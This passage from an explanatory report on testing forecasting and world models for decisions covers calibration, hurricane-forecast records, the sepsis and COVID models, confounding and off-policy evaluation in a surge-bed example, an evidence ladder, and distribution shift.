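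A calibration plot shows the fault, with the stated probability on the horizontal axis and how often the event happened on the vertical axis. Perfectly calibrated forecasts lie on the diagonal. Here the points for 2 and 70 per cent are on or very near it, but the point for 10 per cent is well above it, so the model understates the risk in those weeks. The authority should also draw lines at 0.2 on both axes. A point to the left of the vertical line and above the horizontal one marks a group of forecasts that leads to the wrong choice.

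The Brier score breaks down into three parts that show why the fault had so little effect on it. For each group $k$ of $n_k$ forecasts out of $N$, let $p_k$ be the stated probability, $o_k$ the observed frequency and $\bar o$ the overall frequency:

$$\text{BS} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(p_k - o_k)^2}_{\text{calibration error}} - \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(o_k - \bar o)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar o(1-\bar o)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

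Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate risky weeks from safe ones. In the example, the sum is $0.008 - 0.070 + 0.162$. The model separates weeks well, which more than offsets its calibration error. Good calibration is not enough on its own, because a forecaster who states 20 per cent every week has no calibration error but also no resolution, and so gives the authority no help in choosing a week.

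The number of cases limits what can be concluded from a plot. If 10 per cent were the right probability and the weeks were independent, 15 or more overloads in 50 weeks would occur less than once in 10,000 tries, so the forecast is almost certainly wrong. But if the right probability were 20 per cent, the threshold for opening the beds, 15 or more would still occur about 6 per cent of the time. The evidence that the authority should have opened the beds is therefore much weaker than the evidence against the forecast. Real overloads also cluster during epidemics, which weakens both conclusions.

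The hurricane center publishes plots like these for its own forecasts of whether a patch of disturbed weather will become a tropical cyclone. Its forecasters made 664 such forecasts for the Atlantic in 2025. The two-day probabilities were generally well calibrated, but cyclones formed more often than forecast when the seven-day probability was 10 to 30 per cent. This is the same kind of error as in the surge-bed example, and it would matter to anyone whose threshold for acting lies in that range.

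### Learned weather models in daily use

Weather forecasting has the fullest record of learned models in operation. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has run the single-forecast version of its model AIFS since 25 February 2025 and the ensemble version since 1 July 2025. It moved both to version 2 on 12 May 2026. Four times a day, the ensemble produces 51 forecasts covering the next 15 days. It runs alongside the physics-based system (ECMWF, 2025).

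According to *An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025), AIFS had a long prospective test before it became operational, running four times a day from October 2023 with its forecasts open to the public. The first operational version still had a fault in its precipitation forecasts, and the developers released a correction in August 2025. A good record for one version is therefore not enough to approve the next, and scoring has to continue after approval.

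In December 2025, NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, introduced three forecasting systems. The first produces a single learned forecast, the second produces a learned ensemble, and the third combines 31 learned forecasts with 31 from the agency's physics-based ensemble. NOAA's *NCEP AIGEFS/HGEFS Operational Verification* reports that the learned ensemble stays skilful for about a day longer than the physics-based one, and that the combination consistently outperforms both. An earlier account, insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025), put the learned ensemble's advantage at 18 to 24 hours. These are the agency's summaries of its own tests, but its hurricane forecasts can be checked more closely against the record.

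### The hurricane record

The 2025 season was the first in which the hurricane center used the new learned models in real time. According to the National Weather Service (2026), the center verified and tested the tools with its partners before using any of them for operational decisions. Cangialosi and colleagues later compared DeepMind's ensemble average with physics-based models and the center's official forecasts. They counted only cases for which every forecast was available. These are the average track errors in nautical miles (1.85 kilometres each):

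| Track forecast, 2025 | Atlantic, 1 day | 3 days | 5 days | Eastern Pacific, 1 day | 3 days | 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (CLIPER5) | 88.8 | 293.5 | 428.8 | 71.6 | 230.9 | 403.7 |
| US global physics model (GFS) | 46.0 | 128.6 | 362.3 | 30.0 | 78.2 | 159.1 |
| European global physics model | 37.8 | 102.7 | 174.5 | 35.1 | 71.0 | 136.1 |
| US regional hurricane model (HAFS-A) | 45.1 | 107.1 | 180.2 | 32.7 | 85.4 | 163.1 |
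| Weighted average of models (HCCA) | 31.3 | 87.4 | 162.4 | 26.3 | 57.3 | 121.3 |
| Official forecast | 31.1 | 81.4 | 168.5 | 27.3 | 52.6 | 111.9 |
| DeepMind | 26.4 | 66.5 | 173.1 | 27.5 | 45.3 | 87.3 |
| Number of cases | 170 | 103 | 59 | 157 | 87 | 49 |

DeepMind's three-day track error in the Atlantic was 35 per cent smaller than that of the best physics-based model in the table, and 18 per cent smaller than the official forecast's. At five days its lead in the Atlantic had disappeared, while in the Pacific it was 22 per cent better than the official forecast. The average intensity errors, in knots, are less one-sided:

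| Intensity forecast, 2025 | Atlantic, 1 day | 3 days | 5 days | Eastern Pacific, 1 day | 3 days | 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (Decay-SHIFOR5) | 13.7 | 31.0 | 37.3 | 11.7 | 19.3 | 24.3 |
| US global physics model (GFS) | 12.8 | 25.8 | 32.2 | 11.4 | 17.1 | 18.5 |
| European global physics model | 14.8 | 29.6 | 35.3 | 12.6 | 20.3 | 26.0 |
| US regional hurricane model (HAFS-A) | 10.7 | 16.2 | 21.8 | 10.6 | 13.8 | 12.0 |
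| Weighted average of models (HCCA) | 9.2 | 17.7 | 21.3 | 7.2 | 11.3 | 14.1 |
| Official forecast | 9.3 | 14.6 | 20.4 | 7.9 | 10.5 | 14.2 |
| DeepMind | 9.4 | 14.6 | 21.9 | 8.6 | 12.9 | 16.7 |
| Number of cases | 174 | 104 | 59 | 157 | 87 | 49 |

In the Atlantic, DeepMind roughly matched the official forecast. In the Pacific it was worse at all three horizons, and its five-day error was 39 per cent larger than HAFS-A's. Alet and colleagues report better results from the backtest on storms from 2023 and 2024, in which WeatherNext Cyclones had a smaller intensity error than HAFS-A at every horizon, though the difference was statistically significant only from half a day to about three days. The live results are consistent with the backtest at those horizons but cast doubt on it at the others.

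Counting only shared cases makes a large difference here. DeepMind's forecasts were not available for the first five Pacific storms. The official five-day track error in the Pacific was 100.2 nautical miles over the whole season, but 111.9 on the cases in the table. Comparing DeepMind's 87.3 with the whole-season figure would have understated its lead by nearly half.

Forecasters began using the learned models as guidance during the season, so these results don't compare the model with official forecasts made independently of it. John Cangialosi and Jonathan Martinez, who wrote the center's review with two colleagues, also co-wrote DeepMind's paper. However, DeepMind has published its forecasts in real time since June 2025, so nobody could adjust them after the storms had passed. The cases are also not all independent evidence, because the center issues a new forecast every six hours and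 many cases come from the same storm.

Only preliminary figures are available for 2026. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports results up to 6 September for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific together. DeepMind again had the smallest track errors, as much as 30 per cent below the official forecast at five days. Its intensity forecasts were as accurate as the official ones, and the weighted average HCCA was more accurate than both. The data came from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the hurricane center who is another author of DeepMind's paper. The Atlantic will add little evidence on strong storms because it had only one hurricane all season, according to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026).

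Some learned models forecast a storm's track well but not its intensity. ECMWF's AIFS also had smaller track errors than the official forecast in 2025, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026), but it showed essentially no skill on intensity. The training method is part of the cause. In ECMWF's *Evaluating training strategies in tropical cyclone forecasts*, a model trained the same way as the operational AIFS tracked storms well but made them far too weak. A version without the final training on rollouts kept most of the track accuracy and beat the physics-based model on intensity more than 36 hours ahead.

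In August, *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues, 2026) introduced a remedy that corrects the forecasts after the model has run. According to Lowry, it cut the intensity error to a third in backtests on 2025, but so far it covers only the single forecast, not the ensemble. An emergency manager who looked only at the track scores would have had no warning of the intensity errors. Forecasts of record-breaking weather also need a separate test.

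Someone ordering an evacuation needs forecasts that are steady as well as accurate. In The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), Dan Brown of the hurricane center warns that individual models can "wildly flip" from one run to the next. DeepMind had the smallest track errors for Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to Hawaii in September 2026, but Lowry notes that its early forecasts jumped around far more than the official ones. The center accepts a small loss of accuracy in return for steadier forecasts, and it measures the changes between successive forecasts as well as their errors. A health authority could do the same, since it can't easily call nurses in one day and send them home the next.

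Combining models has worked better than replacing old ones. If two unbiased forecasts have errors with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and a correlation of $\rho$, the error of their average has a standard deviation of

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2}}$$

If the two forecasts' errors have a correlation of 0.5, their average is 13 per cent more accurate than either forecast, but if the correlation is 1, the average is no better. Alet and colleagues found that their model's errors were often less correlated with those of physics-based models than those models' errors were with each other. In backtests, adding the model to the center's usual averages reduced track error by 28 per cent and intensity error by 6 per cent, averaged over horizons. Brown says the center added DeepMind's model to some of its averages in 2026.

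### Two records from health

The record in medicine is less encouraging. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the Epic sepsis model, which estimates a hospital patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The study's main measure was the area under the curve, the probability that the model gives a higher score to a patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not. Random guessing would score 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the study found 0.63.

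At the alert threshold examined, the model flagged 18 per cent of all stays but missed 67 per cent of the patients with sepsis. Only 12 per cent of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight of them to find one case. The area under the curve does not measure calibration, since doubling every stated risk would leave it unchanged. A hospital choosing an alert threshold therefore needs figures such as the rates of flagged stays, missed cases and correct alerts, as well as the area under the curve.

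Part of the problem is leakage through timing. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran and colleagues found that the model scored well on predictions from the whole hospital stay, but near chance on those made before doctors had shown signs of suspecting sepsis, for example by ordering a blood culture. A model that uses doctors' orders as inputs can score well by picking up what doctors already suspect, which is of little use as an early warning. Epic has since revised the model, so both studies evaluated an older version, but they still show why a hospital should test a product on its own patients, using only what staff knew when an alert could have helped.

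The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub resembles the surge-bed problem more closely. From April 2020 it collected weekly forecasts from more than 90 research groups before the outcomes were known. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality in the United States* (Cramer et al., 2022) scored 27 individual models' forecasts of deaths up to October 2021, using the weighted interval score, an approximation of the CRPS. About a third of the models failed to beat a baseline that carried the latest weekly count forward, with a spread based on past changes. The ensemble, which combined the groups' forecasts, was the most consistently accurate, while the ranking of individual models varied between places and periods. The average error was three to five times larger at 20 weeks than at one week.

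*Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez et al., 2024) evaluated forecasts of cases, which rise before deaths do. Most models beat the baseline overall. But while cases were growing in the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, the ranges that should have contained the outcome 95 per cent of the time did so less than half the time. A health authority has to decide about extra beds in those weeks, so it should score forecasts for weeks of rising admissions separately. Otherwise, many quiet weeks can produce a good average despite poor forecasts during a surge.

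### Why weather is easier to score

Weather forecasts are easier to score for three reasons. Outcomes arrive every day from all over the world, so a service can detect a small improvement in its forecasts within months. Forecasts and observations are widely available, so outsiders can check a developer's claims. Finally, a forecast does not change the weather. A sepsis alert, by contrast, can lead a doctor to give antibiotics early, and if the patient then stays well, a correct alert looks like a false alarm.

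The surge-bed forecast shares the last advantage, but the authority has far less data. In the worked example, the authority needed five years to collect 50 forecasts of 10 per cent. Ten similar authorities could collect as many in six months by pooling their records, though the cases would not be independent because the same epidemic would affect them all. The authority should also use the CRPS to score the forecast number of patients every week, because this provides information even when no overload occurs.

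## Testing what the model says about actions nobody took

A backtest can check a forecast against what actually happened. A comparison between two actions is harder to check because we only see the outcome of the action taken. If the authority opens the surge beds one week, nobody finds out how that week would have gone with the beds closed.

Until now the authority has mostly assumed that opening surge beds averts the whole loss, so it only needed to forecast patient numbers. Suppose instead that the beds prevent only some overloads, because extra staff sometimes arrive late or patients outnumber even the extra beds. The authority then has to learn how much opening the beds helps, and it can draw the wrong conclusion from its records.

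### A calibrated model that recommends the wrong action

The authority has records of 200 weeks, 100 from severe outbreaks and 100 from mild ones. Staff usually opened the beds when an outbreak looked severe:

| Outbreak | Surge beds | Weeks | Overloads | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | Open | 80 | 24 | 30% |
| Severe | Closed | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| Mild | Open | 20 | 1 | 5% |
| Mild | Closed | 80 | 8 | 10% |

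Opening the beds halves the risk of an overload, whether or not the week is severe. But overloads occurred in 25 per cent of the weeks with open beds and 20 per cent of the weeks with closed beds, because most of the weeks with open beds were severe.

A model trained on these records without the severity column would forecast a 25 per cent chance of overload with the beds open and 20 per cent with them closed. Both forecasts are calibrated, and would stay so as long as staff kept opening the beds in the same circumstances. But a manager who used the model to decide whether to open the beds would wrongly conclude that opening them causes overloads.

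Severity is a confounder here, meaning that it influences both the action and the outcome. To find the effect of an intervention, the authority has to weight the risks by how common severe and mild weeks are, regardless of how often staff opened the beds in each:

$$P(\text{overload} \mid do(\text{open})) = 0.5 \times 0.30 + 0.5 \times 0.05 = 0.175$$

The same calculation for closed beds gives 0.35. Opening the beds every week would therefore cut the risk from 35 to 17.5 per cent.

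Opening the beds still isn't worthwhile every week. With an opening cost of 2 million and a loss of 10 million, a severe week costs 5 million on average with the beds open and 6 million with them closed. A mild week costs 2.5 million with them open and 1 million with them closed. Opening the beds only in severe weeks costs an average of 3 million a week, compared with 3.5 million for never opening them and 3.75 million for always opening them. The staff's actual practice cost 3.25 million a week.

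Adding severity to the model is not enough if it leaves out whether the beds were open. It would then forecast a 36 per cent risk of overload in severe weeks, the average of 30 per cent with the beds open and 60 per cent with them closed, weighted by how often staff opened them. This forecast is calibrated too, but it is low only because staff usually opened the beds. Since the beds avert half the loss, opening them is worthwhile only above a forecast risk of 40 per cent, so the authority would keep them closed. Overloads would then occur in 60 per cent of severe weeks.

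Some robot systems use a different method to choose actions. They predict a likely future, then infer which action goes with it. Yu (2026), in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, compares these systems with programs that simply copy recorded decisions. If both learn perfectly from the same records, they choose each action with the same probability:

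$$\int p(y \mid h)\,p(a \mid h, y)\,dy = p(a \mid h)$$

Here $h$ is the history, $y$ the future and $a$ the action. Averaging over the predicted futures reproduces what people did in the past. Predicting the future may still make such a system easier to train, for example because it can learn from video. But if the authority used this system, it would open the beds in 80 per cent of severe weeks and 20 per cent of mild ones, as staff already do. To improve on the staff's decisions, a system has to predict the outcome of each available action and compare those outcomes.

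### When records are enough

Yu lists three conditions under which the link between action and outcome in the records equals the action's effect:

| Condition | Meaning | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The recorded action is the one the authority is now considering | The log lists beds as open when half of them had no nurse |
| Conditional exchangeability | Among weeks that look alike in the records, nothing else that affects overloads influenced the choice | A manager opened the beds after a phone call that nobody logged |
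| Positivity | Every action had some chance of being taken in every kind of week | Staff opened the beds in all severe weeks |

Consistency can fail badly when people's actions are recorded by survey. *Toward World Models for Epidemiology* (Memon, Su and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in Kenya in which 12 per cent of people reported not wearing masks, while observers found that nearly 90 per cent were not complying. A model trained on the survey answers would learn the effect of saying one wears a mask rather than the effect of wearing one.

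Yu and colleagues think the conditions hold in fully recorded simulators and many tabletop robot experiments, where the log contains all the information the controller had and every command it gave. The conditions generally fail when a robot model learns from videos of people. No one recorded the actions in those videos, so another program has to infer them, and its mistakes become part of what the model learns.

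Counting weeks lets the authority check positivity, but not whether there are hidden confounders. Suppose nobody had recorded severity, so the authority knew only that overloads occurred in 25 per cent of weeks with open beds and 20 per cent of weeks with closed ones. The beds might halve the risk, as in the example. Or they might have no effect, and staff might have opened them in slightly riskier weeks. Both explanations fit the records equally well, and another 200 weeks of the same kind of data would not show which is right. If opening the beds cost 1 million a week, opening them every week would save 0.75 million a week under the first explanation and lose 1 million a week under the second.

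Yu proves a general result of this kind. He constructs a family of two-action environments in which any method that learns only from records falls short of the best policy in at least one of them. A single informative intervention is enough to find the best policy in each. The proof assumes that the learner knows the exact distribution of outcomes after the intervention, which the authority would need many weeks to estimate.

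### Off-policy evaluation

When the conditions do hold, the authority can use its records to estimate how a new rule would have performed. This is called off-policy evaluation. The simplest version keeps the weeks in which staff happened to do what the new rule requires, and gives more weight to those in which that choice was unusual:

$$\hat V(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\pi(a_i \mid x_i)}{\mu(a_i \mid x_i)}\,c_i$$

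In week $i$, $x_i$ is the situation, $a_i$ is the action and $c_i$ is the cost. The staff took that action with probability $\mu$, and the new rule assigns it probability $\pi$.

Staff choices matched the rule "open the beds only in severe weeks" in 80 severe weeks, when the beds were open, and 80 mild weeks, when they were closed. Staff made these choices 80 per cent of the time, so each week gets a weight of $1/0.8 = 1.25$. The 32 overloads in these weeks count as 40, and the 80 openings count as 100. The total cost is $40 \times 10 + 100 \times 2 = 600$ million over 200 weeks, or 3 million a week. This is the correct cost of the rule, even though staff never followed it consistently.

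The estimate is less reliable for rules that depart further from past practice. Evaluating "always open" means using the 20 mild weeks with open beds to represent all 100 mild weeks, so each gets a weight of 5. Only one of those 20 weeks had an overload. If a second had one too, the estimated risk would rise from 17.5 to 20 per cent.

If a plan covers several weeks, the weekly weights multiply. If a six-week plan requires the less common action every week, a matching run in the records gets a weight of $5^6 = 15{,}625$. Ten years of records will almost certainly contain no such run.

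Alternatively, the authority can fit a world model to the records and simulate the new rule. The result varies less by chance but includes the model's errors. Doubly robust methods combine the two approaches by starting from the model's prediction and correcting it with the weighted records. The result is right on average if either the model or the estimate of $\mu$ is right, provided there are no hidden confounders. For rules close to past practice, the authority should calculate both the weighted and the simulated estimates, since a large disagreement means at least one is wrong.

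### Natural experiments, trials and staged roll-outs

In a natural experiment, something unrelated to the risk of overload determines the action. Suppose that for years the authority had opened the beds if and only if the forecast risk was above 20 per cent. Weeks with forecasts of 19 and 21 per cent would have faced almost the same danger, but the beds would have been open only in the 21 per cent weeks. Comparing the two groups gives the effect of the beds in weeks near the threshold, but no direct evidence about weeks with a 60 per cent risk.

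Another kind compares changes in two places. Suppose one region starts using surge beds and its share of weeks with overloads falls from 30 to 20 per cent, while the share in a neighbouring region without them rises from 30 to 35 per cent. The estimated effect is a reduction of 15 percentage points. This assumes that the two regions would have followed parallel trends without the beds, which is doubtful if the first region introduced them because it expected a bad winter.

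A randomised trial removes the need for such assumptions about why people acted. In each eligible week, the authority tosses a coin to decide whether to open the beds, so severity and every unrecorded influence are balanced on average. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in risk from 60 to 30 per cent at the 5 per cent significance level, it would need about 40 severe weeks with open beds and 40 with closed ones. Using several hospitals could collect these weeks faster, but hospitals in the same epidemic don't provide independent evidence, so the total would have to be higher.

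Few boards would agree to randomise whether beds open in a severe week, but they might accept it in borderline weeks, when experienced staff disagree about what to do. They could also use a staged roll-out, in which every hospital eventually gets the beds, in an order decided by lottery. If four of 20 hospitals start each month, the authority can compare the hospitals that have started with those still waiting. However, the comparison will be misleading if patients move from the waiting hospitals to the others, and it may miss effects that appear only after the roll-out ends.

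A trial also tests the world model if someone records the model's predictions beforehand. If the model predicts that opening surge beds will cut the risk by 30 points and the trial finds a cut of 10, the model's rankings of plans are unreliable, even if its forecasts have always been good. A close match would support the model's predictions about surge beds, but it would be little evidence for its predictions about postponing operations, which need a separate trial.

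### The evidence ladder

The calibrated model without the severity column would pass an ordinary backtest and fail this kind of trial. The eight-level ladder that Yu and colleagues propose separates the two kinds of evidence:

| Level | Question | What a good result does not establish |
|---|---|---|
| L0: Visual plausibility | Does the output look realistic? | That the events shown would happen |
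| L1: Logged-future prediction | Does the model predict recorded futures that were kept out of training? | That it can predict what follows a different action |
| L2: Semantic alignment | Does the output show the right task, objects and scene? | That contacts, forces and results are right |
| L3: Physical plausibility | Do objects fall, collide and persist as they should? | That the model predicts the effects of the agent's own actions |
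| L4: Action controllability | Does changing the action change the outcome correctly? | That the model values the outcome correctly |
| L5: Outcome fidelity | Does the model predict success, cost or reward accurately? | That its errors are small enough to rank similar policies |
| L6: Policy ranking | Does the model rank a fixed set of policies as reality does? | That its predictions hold for policies an optimiser finds |
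| L7: Policy optimisation | Does using the model improve real decisions? | That the model deserves the credit, rather than another part of the system |

A model doesn't always have to pass the lower levels to reach a higher one. For example, a model that produces no images has no score at L0 but can still reach L7. Yu and colleagues consider L4 a strong candidate for the minimum level a model needs to support decisions. To test a model at this level, a robot's developers can reset the scene, try two actions from the same starting point and check whether the results differ as the model predicted. A hospital can't repeat a week, so it has to compare averages across a trial instead.

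Yu and colleagues counted a work at a level if it reported at least one number that addressed that level's question. Among the roughly forty works most relevant to decisions, L1 and L7 were the most common levels, and many works reported only those two. If a robot improves after training inside a model, the improvement may come from the optimiser, the reward or the selection of data, and an image-accuracy score doesn't show which. Tests at the levels in between would help separate these causes, but few of the works rank policies, and almost none measure the exploitability gap.

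Yang Yu and his colleagues name four projects, ACEM, PCM, ADM-v2 and WHALE, as the clearest exceptions among works on policy optimisation, because these tested changed actions, new policies, full-length rollouts or uncertainty. Yu is an author of at least three of the four, though he and his colleagues present them as examples of good testing and don't claim they are the best.

For developers who need a single score, Yu and colleagues suggest setting it to zero if the model fails at L4, L5 or L6, so that good images can't make up for wrong effects. Their example for a tabletop robot requires the model to order the effects of actions correctly at least 70 per cent of the time, have a calibration error of at most 0.15 and rank at least 75 per cent of policy pairs correctly. They call these thresholds illustrative and recommend choosing thresholds before the test.

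### Ranking policies against real trials

To test a model at L6, developers run the same policies in the model and in reality, then compare the results. For WorldGym, a video model used as a test environment for robots, they correlated success rates in the model with real ones and checked whether the policies ranked in the same order. In 2025 the Gemini Robotics team applied the method to its own policies in a simulator built on the Veo video model. According to Yu and colleagues, the team also examined rankings under unfamiliar conditions and searched for unsafe behaviour, but the safety findings were qualitative.

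The choice of measure affects how good a model looks. These are the average weekly costs, in millions, of three opening rules, together with the estimates from the model that lacks the severity column:

| Rule | True cost | Model's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Open in severe weeks only | 3.00 | 3.25 |
| Never open | 3.50 | 2.00 |
| Always open | 3.75 | 4.50 |

The model gets two of the three pairs in the right order, so its pairwise ranking accuracy is 67 per cent, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The correlation between the columns is 0.33. Mean maximum rank violation is the average, across policies, of the furthest the model places each one behind a policy that is truly worse. Here it is one third of a place. These measures do not directly show that the model ranks the wrong rule first and that following that rule would cost an extra 0.5 million a week. A buyer should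 therefore ask how much worse the model's top-ranked policy is than the best available one.

A high correlation is also easy to obtain when the policies differ greatly. If three robot policies have true success rates of 10, 50 and 90 per cent, a model with errors of 10 points will still rank them correctly. The same errors could put policies with success rates of 48, 50 and 52 per cent in any order.

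Success rates measured in real trials are uncertain too. A rate of about 50 per cent over 20 trials has a standard error of 11 percentage points. Developers would need about 385 trials of each policy to have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing one that succeeds half the time from one that succeeds 60 per cent of the time. A correlation based on few comparisons is also uncertain. ProWorld's correlation of 0.95 came from 12 policy-task pairs. If the pairs were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 0.83 to 0.99, but pairs that share a policy or a task are not fully independent.

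Since real trials are expensive, Yu and colleagues suggest testing at least three to five policies of clearly different strength, with confidence intervals, plus a few tests of different actions from the same starting position. This can expose a badly wrong model but won't show whether a model can be used to choose between policies of similar strength. The result also depends on how the developers judge success. If they use a program to classify whether the robot completed the task in the generated video, its errors affect the correlation.

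### Epidemic and opioid models

Three projects published in 2026 apply world models to public health measures. Su and colleagues developed EpiMind to plan restrictions and share resources between regions. Memon and colleagues trained a language model to predict how COVID-19 hospitalisations respond to measures. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Policy4OOD*, model how state laws affect deaths from opioid overdoses. In all three, real data can check the forecasts but not the alternatives:

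| Project | Compared with real outcomes | Known only from a simulator or the model itself |
|---|---|---|
| EpiMind | Forecasts of hospital admissions under the measures US states took | Results of every alternative measure |
| COVID-19 language model | How closely proposed measures match past ones | Hospitalisations under the proposed measures |
| Policy4OOD | Forecasts of opioid deaths under the laws in force | Effects of removing, replacing or moving a law |

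Su and colleagues compared EpiMind's plans with simpler ones in a simulator, using a score that combines hospital admissions with the burden of restrictions, where lower is better. EpiMind did slightly worse than a fixed level of restrictions set as high as the shared budget allowed. As the weight on the burden rose, EpiMind scored 55.3, 59.8 and 74.4, while the fixed level scored 54.7, 58.9 and 70.9. Both did far better than no intervention, which scored 13,853.

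In another test, Su and colleagues started a simulator from real conditions in US states. EpiMind's plans led to 29.9 admissions per 100,000 people, compared with 64.1 without intervention. The paper reports this as a 53.4 per cent reduction in a "real-context" evaluation, but the simulator determined how infections responded to restrictions. A standard optimiser's plans led to 30.2 admissions per 100,000. EpiMind had the better overall score in 23 of 36 paired comparisons with the optimiser, a difference that chance could explain ($p = 0.13$). When the researchers held the burden of restrictions equal at every step, the gains from coordinating regions fell below 1 per cent.

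With historical data, Su and colleagues could compare only EpiMind's forecasts with reality. In Texas, EpiMind followed the main peak in admissions more closely than the baseline forecasts did. They also varied the strictness of restrictions in the model at four past dates, and predicted admissions fell each time as restrictions tightened. That is the expected direction, but it doesn't show that the size of the effect is right, and Su and colleagues say the curves from this test do not show causal effects.

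Memon and colleagues' model takes a state's weekly figures and a proposed set of measures, and predicts next week's trend in hospitalisations as one of five categories. Two other language models proposed measures for all 50 states over six weeks from 5 September 2022. In the rollouts, hospitalisations fell by 46.5 per cent under GPT-4o-mini's proposals and 39.1 per cent under Qwen-7B's. Under the measures states actually took, they fell by 37.1 per cent.

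That comparison sets a simulated fall against a real one. If the model also predicted a 46 per cent fall under the historical measures, GPT-4o-mini's proposals would have no advantage. A fair comparison would run both sets of measures through the same model, and checking the historical run against the real outcome would also show the model's error. Memon and colleagues then used the rollouts to revise Qwen-7B's instructions, and the predicted fall grew to 48.7 per cent. But the world model supplied both the feedback and the final score, so some of the gain may come from exploiting its errors. The revised proposals matched 49.5 per cent of past measures, but resembling what governments did does not show that they would have worked better. Memon and colleagues point out that forecasting skill is not the same as usefulness for policy, and call for tests of whether predictions about alternative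 measures are valid.

Policy4OOD has the most detailed test on real outcomes. Ma and colleagues assembled monthly data for the 48 contiguous states from 2019 to 2024, including deaths, unemployment, population, drug offences and the text of laws. A language model turned the laws into networks of linked provisions, such as a monitoring programme that restricts prescriptions. Policy4OOD uses six months of data to predict deaths over the next six. Its average error on the 2023–24 test data was 0.167 on the paper's scale, compared with 0.175 for the next-best model. The error rose to 0.179 without any information about laws, and to 0.240 when the researchers replaced the networks with a short list of hand-written codes, such as whether prescribers had to use a monitoring programme.

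So the text of the laws helps to predict deaths, but the model may not have learned what the laws cause. States may pass certain laws when deaths are already rising, or when they are also spending more on treatment, and the text would then help the model identify those states.

Ma and colleagues then changed the laws inside the model. In Tennessee, they tested a law on the oversight of addiction treatment, which they date to April 2021 in the text but list under 2022 in a table. Removing the law added about 62 predicted deaths between July and December 2021, while replacing it with a Kentucky law on recovery housing reduced predicted deaths by about 46. Passing it six months earlier substantially increased predicted deaths. The researchers suggest that strict oversight introduced too early could push people towards other drugs. Another possible explanation is that the model is unreliable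 when a law appears at an unfamiliar time. They report that the forecast under the actual law followed the real trend, though with a noticeable error. This is weak evidence of the model's accuracy, because the period falls within the training years.

The program also searched for the best laws among a set of candidates. In Tennessee it chose the law the state had passed. In Virginia it replaced two laws on recovery services with a Pennsylvania budget law and a West Virginia law on the organisation of drug policy, and predicted fewer deaths. These results are hypotheses for researchers to investigate, and a legislature should not treat them as estimates of lives saved.

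Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't identify causal effects and that nobody can check the alternative histories against outcomes. They argue that the model's credibility in such cases rests on how accurately it forecasts real events. The surge-bed records show that this is not enough, because a perfectly calibrated model can get even the direction of an effect wrong.

Nobody can observe Tennessee in 2021 both with and without the law. Other states can supply the missing comparison only if they were similar in every respect that mattered except the law. That is hard to ensure, because states pass laws for reasons and often pass several at once. Better evidence depends on how governments introduce measures. A state that plans to fund recovery housing could draw lots to decide which counties start first, and store the model's predictions for each county before paying out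 the money. The difference in deaths between early and late counties would then test a prediction about an action that the model had previously only simulated.

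## Finding where the model stops being reliable

Backtests and trials test a model only under the conditions they cover. A model can pass them all and still fail the next winter because conditions have changed. The authority therefore needs to know under which changes its model remains reliable, and how soon staff would notice a change that makes it unreliable.

### Four kinds of shift

Suppose the model has learned a simple rule: for every 1,000 positive tests in one week, 20 new intensive-care patients arrive the next. Distribution shift could affect it in four ways:

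| Shift | What happens | Forecast | Patients who arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed inputs | A huge wave brings 3,000 positive tests, twice the previous record | 60 | 60, if the rule still holds at that level |
| Changed dynamics | A new variant makes people twice as likely to need intensive care, and 1,000 test positive | 20 | 40 |
| Changed measurement | Free testing ends, so the infections that used to produce 1,000 positive tests produce 500 | 10 | 20 |
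| States reached through the model's advice | On the model's advice, hospitals have postponed operations for longer than ever before, and 1,000 people test positive | 20 | 20, plus postponed patients who have become emergencies |

The joint distribution of the inputs $x$ and the outcome $y$ factors as $P(x, y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x)$. A change in the inputs alters $P(x)$, while a change in the dynamics alters $P(y \mid x)$.

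Changed dynamics and changed measurement can look the same in the data. The new variant and the end of free testing each double the number of patients per 1,000 positive tests, from 20 to 40. Doubling the rule's multiplier would correct next week's forecast in both cases. But the new variant will fill twice as many beds at the peak of a wave, while the end of free testing adds no patients. To tell the two apart, staff need a measure of infection that doesn't depend on who gets tested, such as the amount of virus in sewage.

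An ordinary backtest can't reveal the fourth kind of shift. Yu and colleagues distinguish open-loop tests, in which the model predicts from the real history, from closed-loop tests, in which a policy acts on the model's own predictions and the model has to continue from there. They write that many world models do well in the first and much worse in the second. The authority's backtest is open-loop, since every forecast starts from a situation that past staff decisions produced. (People may also change their behaviour in response to a forecast or a measure, which is a separate problem.)

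The training records can come from unusual conditions. Ma and colleagues trained their opioid model on data from 2019 to 2024 and acknowledge that the pandemic may have made those years' dynamics unusual. A state using the model now would face different dynamics because the emergency has ended.

### Removing the strongest storms

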